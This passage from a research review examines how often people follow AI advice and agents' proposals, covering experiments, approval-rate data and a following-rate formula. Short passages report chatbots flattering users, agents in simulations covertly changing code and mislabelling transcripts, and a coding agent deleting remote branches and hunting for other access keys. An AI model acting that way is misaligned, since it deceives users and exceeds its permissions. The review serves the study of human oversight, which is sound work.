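Relationship advice can do harm by agreeing with the person who asks for it. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports on research led by Myra Cheng, who found that chatbots tended to side with users on personal matters, even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and adds that such agreement made people less inclined to act considerately towards others in a conflict. Advice not to apologise looks sensible to someone who is sure that a quarrel is the other person's fault, and gives them no reason to be suspicious.

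In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, a chatbot's overall tendency to please did not predict whether people followed its advice. When the researchers examined flattery separately, it did predict this, but they had not planned that analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating.

But people don't accept every kind of advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. A bad reason may be worse than none, because it gives people something to object to. That could explain the apparent conflict with the trolley experiments, where removing the argument made no difference.

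In Akbulut and colleagues' own experiment, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent and useful they found it, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. A single conversation, like the one in the UK trial, may therefore be a poor guide to how a regular user would respond.

People may be harmed more by ignoring AI financial advice than by following it. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes simulations by Taha Choukmhane and colleagues in which following AI advice moved simulated users closer to the saving and spending that are optimal in standard economic models. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, most simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings, while around 40% of the real people who had written the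 questions had less than $10,000. However, the simulated users followed the advice, which real people may not do for long. The advice also adjusted poorly to a sudden loss of income, when a mistake would do the most harm.

### Conversations in real use

Records of ordinary conversations avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Anthropic explains that an automated, privacy-preserving tool applied these definitions to conversations from one week in December 2025. The Decoder, a news site, gives the rates for severe cases:

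| Severe potential for | Rate | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted view of reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Distorted value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Distorted action | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Milder forms occurred in about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. The rates were substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships, and rose over time. In some cases, Claude wrote an entire personal message that the user appeared to send word for word.

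The tool measured only potential harm, because it analyzed conversations with Claude and could not detect whether the user then sent the message, left the partner or took the pill. Rare events are also hard to count with an automated classifier. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, the tool flags about 770 conversations in every million. If it wrongly flagged 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000, about 500 of the 770 would be false alarms. It could also miss harm that leaves no trace in the conversation, such as when a user takes a wrong dose given in an otherwise ordinary answer.

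Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. Some may have rated a conversation before acting on it, or before they had reason to regret it. Whatever the reason, ratings are a poor way for a company to find harmful advice.

### From intention to observed action

The estimates change with what researchers measure, and no measure yet gives the share of people who act on harmful personal advice.

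| What researchers recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| Intention: imagined patients' willingness to follow inaccurate answers (Shekar and colleagues) | 3.85 out of 5 |
| Choice: diagnosis changed in an invented case when the AI disagreed (Röthlingshöfer and colleagues) | 45.7% |
| Report: people who said they had followed filtered advice (Luettgau and colleagues) | 75.6% |
| Conversation records: severe potential for distorted action (Sharma and colleagues) | 1 in 6,000 |

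The advice was different each time, so these figures can't be read as a steady decline from what people say to what they do. The 75.6% figure covers mostly sensible suggestions that people had asked for. The 1 in 6,000 figure is a share of all conversations, most of which contained no harmful advice.

In the UK trial, people's intention to follow the advice strongly predicted whether they later reported following it. But both answers came from the same person, who may have wanted to appear consistent or to please the researchers. Even if half of those who hadn't acted on the advice claimed they had, and everyone who had acted reported it, 51% of people would still have followed the advice, though it may not have changed what they did.

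Recording behaviour as it happens would reduce the uncertainty. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, 81 people logged their meals every day, so the researchers could compare their diets in the first and last weeks. People can still leave food out of a diary, but they don't have to remember three weeks later whether they took some advice. Medical studies often record much less. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which only 31% of ChatGPT's answers to self-diagnosis questions were correct, and notes that nobody measured how often such answers led to a misdiagnosis or delayed treatment.

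*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide is toxic in large amounts and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. Tests found far too much of it in his blood, which confirmed that he had been consuming it. He recovered in hospital.

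The case shows that someone can consult a chatbot and then seriously harm himself over months, despite having time to reconsider. What ChatGPT told him is unknown, because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, it mentioned bromide as a replacement for chloride, which makes sense in cleaning, for example, but not in food. The man may have applied a correct answer to the wrong purpose. He had also decided to give up chloride before he asked, so the answer may have seemed to fit his plan rather than strike him as strange. The case doesn't show how often people follow such advice, because those who read the same answer and kept using table salt never came to a doctor's attention.

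## What makes people check before they act

The man who poisoned himself with bromide had three months to ask a pharmacist. Researchers have tried several ways to make people check sooner that affect different parts of the decision. A warning lowers people's expectations before they see the advice, and an explanation can make the advice easier to check. A forced delay gives people time to think for themselves, and accountability gives them a reason to make the effort.

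Anything that just makes people more suspicious will also make them reject good advice. A remedy works if people follow fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting many more right ones.

### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with an invented disease. Participants classified images of tissue as diseased or healthy, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. For the first 60 images, a supposed AI displayed its classification above the tissue. It was wrong on ten images, all of the same kind, with a 60/40 split between the colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

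The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
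| 2 | It can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Nothing about mistakes | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | It can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Nothing about mistakes | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing an AI's errors protects people better than stating its accuracy, but the difference between those two groups in the first experiment was not significant. They also describe earlier work by Kim and Song, in which people followed an AI less after reading either that it was 80% accurate or that it had a 20% error rate, and the wording made no difference.

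The second and third experiments used the same general warning. It clearly reduced errors in the second but had no detectable effect in the third while the AI was on. Across both experiments, people who read the warning followed about 24% of the wrong recommendations, compared with about 32% for those who didn't.

The warnings led people to reject almost no correct advice, because they could see the right answer for themselves. This also makes their remaining errors harder to excuse. In the third experiment, people without AI advice rarely misclassified the images that the AI got wrong, while people with it did so about a third of the time, whether or not they had read the warning. Across all 60 images, people with AI advice made about twice as many errors as people without it (roughly 6% against 3%).

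Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated afterwards that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%, yet they followed more of the wrong recommendations than any other group. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people with AI advice said they had noticed errors. Participants may have caught some mistakes and missed others, or trusted the AI over their own eyes when the colours were nearly balanced.

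Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning in the third experiment stopped people from repeating the AI's mistakes after the AI was turned off. Their evidence is that people who had used the AI without reading the warning differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while people who had read the warning did not. But the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly from each other, so the warning's benefit is uncertain.

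### The effort of rejecting a suggestion

A person who suspects a mistake may still let it pass if rejecting it means more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, with one suggested figure for each, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. Half also had to type the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

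The extra work made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, so accuracy was about the same. It was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the researchers detected no difference after accounting for people's characteristics and the time they spent.

Beck and colleagues present this mainly as a danger, and it is one wherever accepting a wrong suggestion does more damage than rejecting a right one. An approval prompt for an AI agent could create the same problem if accepting took one click and rejecting meant redoing the work.

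The kind of mistake mattered much more than the typing did. People caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% when spotting the mistake required understanding the rules for counting emissions. People who don't understand a rule can't use it to spot a mistake, however easy it is to reject a figure. That may also be why a bonus for the most accurate participants had no effect.

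About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Choosing sceptical reviewers might help, but the researchers did not assign people their attitudes, so another difference between the groups could explain the result.

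### Explanations that people can check

Explaining an AI's answers did less to help people catch its mistakes than many designers had hoped. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that this is because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and reading an explanation often takes about as much effort as doing the task.

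In a test using mazes, a simulated AI suggested which of four exits was the right one, and it was correct 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no detectable difference in the small and medium ones. Tracing the route saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve without help, but saves much more in a large one. People who saw the route in the large mazes also chose the right exit more often, so they were not simply rejecting more suggestions.

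The explanation also had to be easy to follow. When the AI gave its route as a list of steps ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. In another test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed the AI to a wrong exit. With so few people, the true rate of following it to a wrong exit could still be several per cent. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

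Vasconcelos and colleagues designed these explanations to contain a visible flaw whenever the AI's answer was wrong. Real systems don't guarantee this, so a chatbot may suggest the wrong diagnosis and give an explanation in which a patient can't find a flaw.

An explanation that people can't check may simply persuade them. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, had people walk through a virtual office behind a robot that led them in a figure of eight around the desks. An emergency then began. A crowd ran one way, and the robot pointed the other. About 60 people saw each of these messages:

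| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same question, adding "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same question, adding "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same question, adding "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Nayyar and colleagues worded "because I am a robot" to sound like a reason without containing one. They suggest that such empty explanations can make people trust a robot too much. But only the last two groups followed the robot significantly more often than the group without a message, which came from an earlier study. The most persuasive message, which cited the robot's knowledge of "the closest exit", is stronger evidence for concern. The two exits were equally far away, so this knowledge was no reason to prefer the robot's direction, but people could not find that out before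 they had to choose.

A longer message, in which the robot described its training and its camera, persuaded no more people than the short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

Other explanations describe the system as a whole instead of a single answer. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. People agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, not a significant difference. Their accuracy stayed close to 60% throughout, and they rated the version with the chart as the least usable.

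The researchers had generated the charts at random, so a chart could hardly have helped people tell whether the recommendation beside it was wrong.

Daish and colleagues' main finding is that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with the AI, and 11.1 with the AI and the chart. But a gap calculated from a few decisions will be large by chance. A person with no bias who was right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16, and 14 over 32. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions in the three conditions did not matter. But chance alone would produce nearly the same pattern, so the study is very weak evidence that the charts reduced bias.

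### Making people think first

A designer can make advice harder to accept without thinking, instead of making it easier to check. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways to do this, called cognitive forcing functions. Some people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to give their own answer first. The comparison group saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

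For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement that tasted similar but contained less. The AI identified the ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the meals. When it was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three forcing groups.

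The next table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The paper reports averages for all meals and for the meals the AI got wrong. The figures for the meals it got right are estimates based on those averages.

| | Meals the AI got right | Meals the AI got wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Forced to wait, click or answer first | 67% | 27% | 57% |

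Forcing people to think raised their scores by about 19 points on the meals the AI got wrong and lowered them by about 5 on the meals it got right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. Even when forced to think, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

The three methods did not differ detectably, so there is no evidence here that having people answer first works better than making them wait. The methods helped less with the complete decision, including the replacement. There, people followed the AI's wrong suggestions 30% of the time without forcing and 26% with it, and the difference was not significant.

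Buçinca and colleagues then divided the participants by how much they enjoyed demanding mental work. Those who enjoyed it more chose the wrong ingredient the AI recommended 77% of the time without forcing and 57% with it. For the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which could have been due to chance. The first group also trusted the forcing designs less and were less keen to use them, while the others had no clear preference.

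The researchers worry that forcing functions could widen the gap between people who enjoy hard thinking and people who don't, but their results give only limited support for this. When the AI was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient much more often with forcing functions (up from 8% to 29% in one group and from 9% to 26% in the other). For the complete decision, however, the benefit appeared mainly among people who enjoy hard thinking.

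Some participants who saw the suggestion immediately also saw the AI's confidence, as a percentage, when it was unsure. This made no detectable difference to their performance. One experiment with percentages is little evidence about a language model that expresses doubt in words, but either way of expressing doubt is useful only if it accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and marks 6 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones as uncertain. A user who checks only those 15 answers can find 6 of the 10 mistakes with 15% of the effort of checking everything. But the user may be less likely to question the other 4 mistakes than if the model had never marked any answer as uncertain, because unmarked answers now seem confident.

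### Accountability and practice with failures

Experiments on accountability have given conflicting results. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as showing that accountability can improve performance. But in the 1998 cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Airline pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so the experiment may have added little accountability. What people have to answer for probably matters too, since someone whose manager judges them on speed has a reason to skip the checks.

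Training can include examples of the aid going wrong. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the system miss a fault, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who saw it miss a fault later made fewer omission errors than the others, but about as many commission errors.

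The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect on commission errors. But the result also makes sense if people learn about the particular kind of failure they have seen. When the system misses a fault, people learn that there can be a fault even when the system reports none, but they get little reason to doubt a diagnosis when it gives one. In the life-support simulator, people who had already seen the system give a wrong diagnosis were less likely to accept the next one. Training to prevent commission errors should therefore probably include wrong recommendations as well as missing ones.

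People may also need to notice a failure before it makes them more careful. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the first three suggested figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the rest. This had no detectable effect on how participants handled the next seven. Some of those who started with wrong figures may have accepted them, and so had no reason to become more careful.

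### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch the mistakes of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in medicine and employment. Under Article 14, companies that provide these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, which the article names, and can disregard or override the system's output. Vicente and Matute cite legal scholars who object that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need.

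Knowing that an AI makes mistakes has not reliably kept people from following its wrong advice. Besides their own results, Vicente and Matute describe a 2023 experiment in which Vered and colleagues told participants that the AI's advice was not always correct and that they could contradict it. The participants still followed its wrong recommendations.

Article 14, however, covers awareness of a human weakness as well as the machine's weaknesses. The closest test is Skitka's flight simulator experiment. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors made about a third fewer commission errors than students who were told only that they could check the aid. The lesson also covered how to prevent the errors, so the result doesn't show the effect of awareness alone.

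*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The later experiments on warnings are consistent with this. People who had read that the AI could be wrong still followed about a quarter of its wrong recommendations on a task they could do almost perfectly without it.

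## When an AI agent proposes the action

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, often proposing actions for a person to approve. For example, a coding agent may read dozens of files, write and test a program, then ask permission to delete the old version. Its user's decision differs from that of a pilot who reads an engine warning, because the pilot still has to operate the controls, while the user needs only a keystroke to run a command the agent has already written.

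Rejecting the command often takes more effort than approving it, because the user must then explain what to do instead or do the work by hand. Extra work of this kind made people reject fewer figures in the greenhouse gas experiment. An agent can also argue for its proposal by citing the user's own data and answering objections, whereas every pilot saw the same fire message.

Long tasks make it harder for users to see what they might object to. By the time an agent delivers its result, it may have made many small choices that the user never saw, each affecting the next. Some of these choices can do harm before anybody reads the output. An agent may also conceal a change, which leaves the user no chance to reject it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which agents covertly changed code, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later.

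Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes less dramatic incidents with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In another case, the agent hit an access error partway through a task and began searching for other access keys without asking. Like the household robot's odd requests, both actions went beyond the task. But they looked like reasonable steps towards what the user wanted, so they are probably harder to recognise as out of scope than a request to pour juice into a plant.

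### A trial with a hidden coin flip

People who hand work to an agent usually assume they still make the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies whether one thing causes another.

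As KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports, each participant spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code. A fictional farming cooperative had run an advisory programme for its members. Participants estimated what the programme had achieved and recommended either extending it or ending it. On the way, they had to make four analytical decisions. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options for these and for the final recommendation:

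| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Only enrolled farms |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

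A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For instance, weighting farms by production measures the programme's effect on the cooperative's total output, while weighting them equally measures its effect on a typical farm.

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants did not know about the coin flips, and KIberblick reports that none of them suspected.

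On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so the figure would have been about 50% if the agent had no influence. Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If nobody went against the agent out of contrariness, then in 72% of decisions participants would have followed the agent whichever option it favoured. In half of those decisions, the coin flip would have matched the choice they would have made anyway, so the agent changed about 36% of the choices.

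None of those choices was a mistake, because the researchers chose decisions that had no right answer. An analyst with no strong preference between two reasonable methods loses little by taking the one offered. The trial therefore shows deference, but the 86% is not an estimate of how many experts would accept a harmful or out-of-scope action.

This deference could still matter when many analysts use the same agent. KIberblick describes a check in which an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If a whole profession relied on such an agent, it would lose much of the variety in methods that helps analysts discover when a result depends on one debatable choice.

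### Few participants had a view to defend

In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Much as in the quiz about film details, participants often had no existing opinion for the advice to contradict, so it could not seem unexpected.

When the agent disagreed with a position participants had already taken, they switched sides 60% of the time. The researchers estimate that the agent's disagreement raised switching by 53 percentage points, which implies that only about 7% would have switched without it. The 60% is a rough figure because it rests on few cases. If participants stated a position first in about 46 of the 200 analytical decisions, the agent would have disagreed in roughly two dozen. The effect is still too large to attribute to chance.

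The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to choose the option it favoured, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if its lean had no effect. But the agent's four earlier leans predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues present this as an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, an agent can largely determine a conclusion without arguing for it, by persuading people on several smaller questions of method.

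The trial also measured how often participants recommended a policy that did not fit their own estimate of the programme's effect, which is closer to what the older experiments on contrary evidence tested. The agent's lean appeared to make this 23 percentage points more common, but with 50 participants the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.110).

The trial used one task with synthetic data, and its participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Specialists in agricultural economics might have started with firmer views about yield and cost. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which calls for some caution about the borderline results but hardly explains a 72-point effect.

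### Where the reasons came from

Afterwards, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

These people gave real arguments for choices they had really made, unlike the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that were never there. They may have left out the agent because people justifying a method normally explain why it is suitable, without saying who suggested it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along.

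An older experiment on house prices, described in The Transmitter, gives better evidence that experts can overlook an influence. Researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgement.

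An employer therefore can't learn how much an agent influenced an analysis just by asking the analyst, and reading the finished report may not help either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse an immigration dataset that 42 human research teams had already studied. Teams with different ideologies had reported different effects, and the agents reproduced 72% of that gap. Although the agents' reports reached opposing conclusions, 78% of them passed review by a majority of independent human experts. Many of the analyses were defensible individually, so the reviewers may not have been careless. To detect a slant, they would have needed to know which other analyses the agent could have run.

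An agent's analysis can be slanted even when nobody has assigned it a side. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examines how the framing of a task affects the agent's analysis when the evidence stays the same. The effect may be smaller when the user knows what the right analysis is and makes this clear in the instructions. If so, the user's expertise could help before there is a persuasive proposal to resist.

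### What users of coding agents approve

In manual mode, Claude Code asks permission before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts; an earlier company figure was 93%. Anthropic attributes such figures to approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve.

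A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects 30 of the 1,000 has a 97% approval rate whether or not the dangerous one is among those 30.

Users are much more critical of plans than of permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user probably has an opinion about that. A permission prompt interrupts the work to show a technical command whose purpose may be obscure. However, people may reject a plan just to change a detail, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at spotting dangerous plans.

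To measure how people respond to dangerous commands, Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%) and approved it 910 times (86%). The 86% figure matches the one in the practitioner trial by coincidence. Testers who approved the command should have blocked it, whereas the practitioners were choosing between two sound methods.

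The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests growing inattention, though part of it may arise because less careful testers approve prompts faster and so get through more of them.

The testers may have been less careful than developers on a real project, because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this could have made them more attentive than usual. Anthropic also used the study to support making auto mode the new default in its own product. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. This second model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

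The AI reviewer let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the human testers blocked only 6 of those 116. Adding a second, human reviewer who behaved like the testers would therefore have caught few of the commands the AI reviewer missed.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions typed directly to the operating system. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, and the share of users with one was growing by about one percentage point a week.

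Anthropic's figures don't separate beginners from experienced users, and they leave out users who approve an action and then interrupt it. The software developer Simon Willison reports on his blog that members of the Claude Code team told him almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode. This hints that people who know an agent well may hand over routine checks instead of reading each prompt more closely. That can be sensible if they save their attention for plans and high-stakes changes, which Anthropic still recommends that users review themselves.

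Experience in the subject may matter more than experience with the tool. In the *Beyond Black Boxes* experiment, 976 managers worked on a strategy problem with an agentic AI system, an ordinary chatbot or no AI. Experienced managers produced better work without becoming overconfident. Highly educated managers became more confident, but their work did not improve to match.

Recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Many users will therefore get to decide whether to approve a harmful action only if Claude Code shows them an approval prompt.

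### Estimating how many people would follow

No experiment has measured how often people act on an agent's harmful proposals in their ordinary work. A simple formula can at least show which quantities matter. Let d be the share of users who notice that a proposal diverges from what they wanted or know to be right. Let f0 be the share who follow it among those who don't notice, and f1 the share who follow it among those who do. Then:

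following rate = (1 − d) × f0 + d × f1

People can fail to act on contrary evidence in three ways. They may not look at it or may look without taking it in, both of which lower d, or they may notice the conflict and trust the machine anyway, which raises f1.

In the second experiment with the life-support simulator, 74 of the 88 students could report the readings they had checked, so they can be counted as having noticed the conflict. One of those 74 followed the aid, as did 10 of the other 14. In the formula, d is therefore 0.84, f1 is 0.01 and f0 is 0.71, which gives a following rate of 12.5%, or 11 of the 88 students.

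An agent's user may be in a much worse position than those students, who had little to do except supervise the system. The input values in the next table are illustrative. Each experiment listed beside them informs one input, but none measured that input for a harmful proposal from an agent.

| Input | Illustrative value | Results that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| d (notice) | 0.4 or 0.8 | People caught 31% of greenhouse gas figures that broke a counting rule and 82% of those with mistyped digits |
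| f0 (follow without noticing) | 0.9 | 10 of 14 students in the life-support simulator; 97% of permission prompts, most of them probably safe |
| f1 (follow despite noticing) | 0.3 | 1 of 74 students in the same simulator; 13 of 43 people who heard a robot's plea to stay on; 13 of 15 dormitory encounters in which people mentioned a possible bomb |

With d = 0.4, the share of users who go ahead is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. With d = 0.8, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. So even if four in five users noticed the problem, about two in five of all users would still go ahead.

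Estimates of f1 vary by far the most, from about 1% to 87%. The students could prove that the aid was wrong and had no reason to go along with it. The dormitory residents had only a passing suspicion, and some mentioned it only when an interviewer asked. The practitioners who changed their position 60% of the time had noticed a disagreement but no danger. What people notice therefore matters as much as whether they notice anything. The next table keeps f0 at 0.9 and varies the other two inputs.

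| Share who notice (d) | f1 = 0.05 | f1 = 0.3 | f1 = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 84% | 87% |
| 0.4 | 56% | 66% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 42% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 30% | 60% |

The more people notice a problem, the more the outcome depends on how readily they refuse, from hardly at all when few notice to almost entirely when nearly everyone does. The table may overstate the benefit of raising d, though, because people who notice a problem only after a prominent warning may be less sure of it than people who found it themselves. They might then go ahead more often, which would raise f1 along with d.

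The tester study suggests that 0.4 can be far too optimistic. Testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If f0 was 0.9 and f1 was 0.3, only 6% of testers can have noticed the danger. If f0 was instead 0.97, the approval rate for ordinary prompts, the figure rises to 16%. The danger was clear to anyone who read the commands carefully, so most testers presumably didn't read them carefully.

The formula also assumes that a person sees the proposal before it takes effect. If a quarter of sessions run with no review and users in the rest follow the proposal at the illustrative rate of 66%, the harmful action would go ahead in about 75% of sessions (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.66).

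### From one user to many

A following rate that sounds low for one person can be high for an organisation. If each user has a 5% chance of acting on a harmful output, and 100 users receive it and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − 0.95^100 = 0.994

If each of 100 people independently has a 5% chance of acting on an AI agent's proposal, the chance that at least one of them acts is over 99%. At 1% per person, it is still 63%. For some harms, such as publishing a password that protects a shared system, one person is enough. For others, the expected number of people who act is more informative. At 5%, a bad command that ruins only the user's own files would hurt about 5 users in 100.

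The 99% figure holds only if users decide independently, and real users often don't. They may read the same warning in a company chat or have the same gap in their knowledge. In an extreme case, 5% of harmful outputs would fool all 100 users and the other 95% would fool none. Each user would still have a 5% chance of acting on any given output, but the chance that at least one did so would fall from 99% to 5%, and whenever one acted, all 100 would. Users who share one agent and one set of habits are probably somewhere between full independence and this extreme.

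### Would real users be more careful?

Developers know their own projects, so someone who maintains a database is more likely than a hired tester to see that a command would delete it. This knowledge is perhaps the best reason to expect people to follow wrong advice less often at work, since professionals in earlier experiments resisted it mainly when they had other information to rely on. Developers also have more to lose, but people in the puzzle experiments who had money at stake and received feedback still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. People in the UK trial of personal advice did not become clearly more cautious as the stakes rose.

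Many companies have a second developer review code before they use it, which gives another chance to catch a mistake. A reviewer with time to read may do better than the paired students in the flight simulator, who caught no more errors than students working alone. But a colleague can also add pressure to comply, as the charge nurse did over the sepsis alert. A reviewer who sees only the finished code may also be unable to tell which decisions came from the agent.

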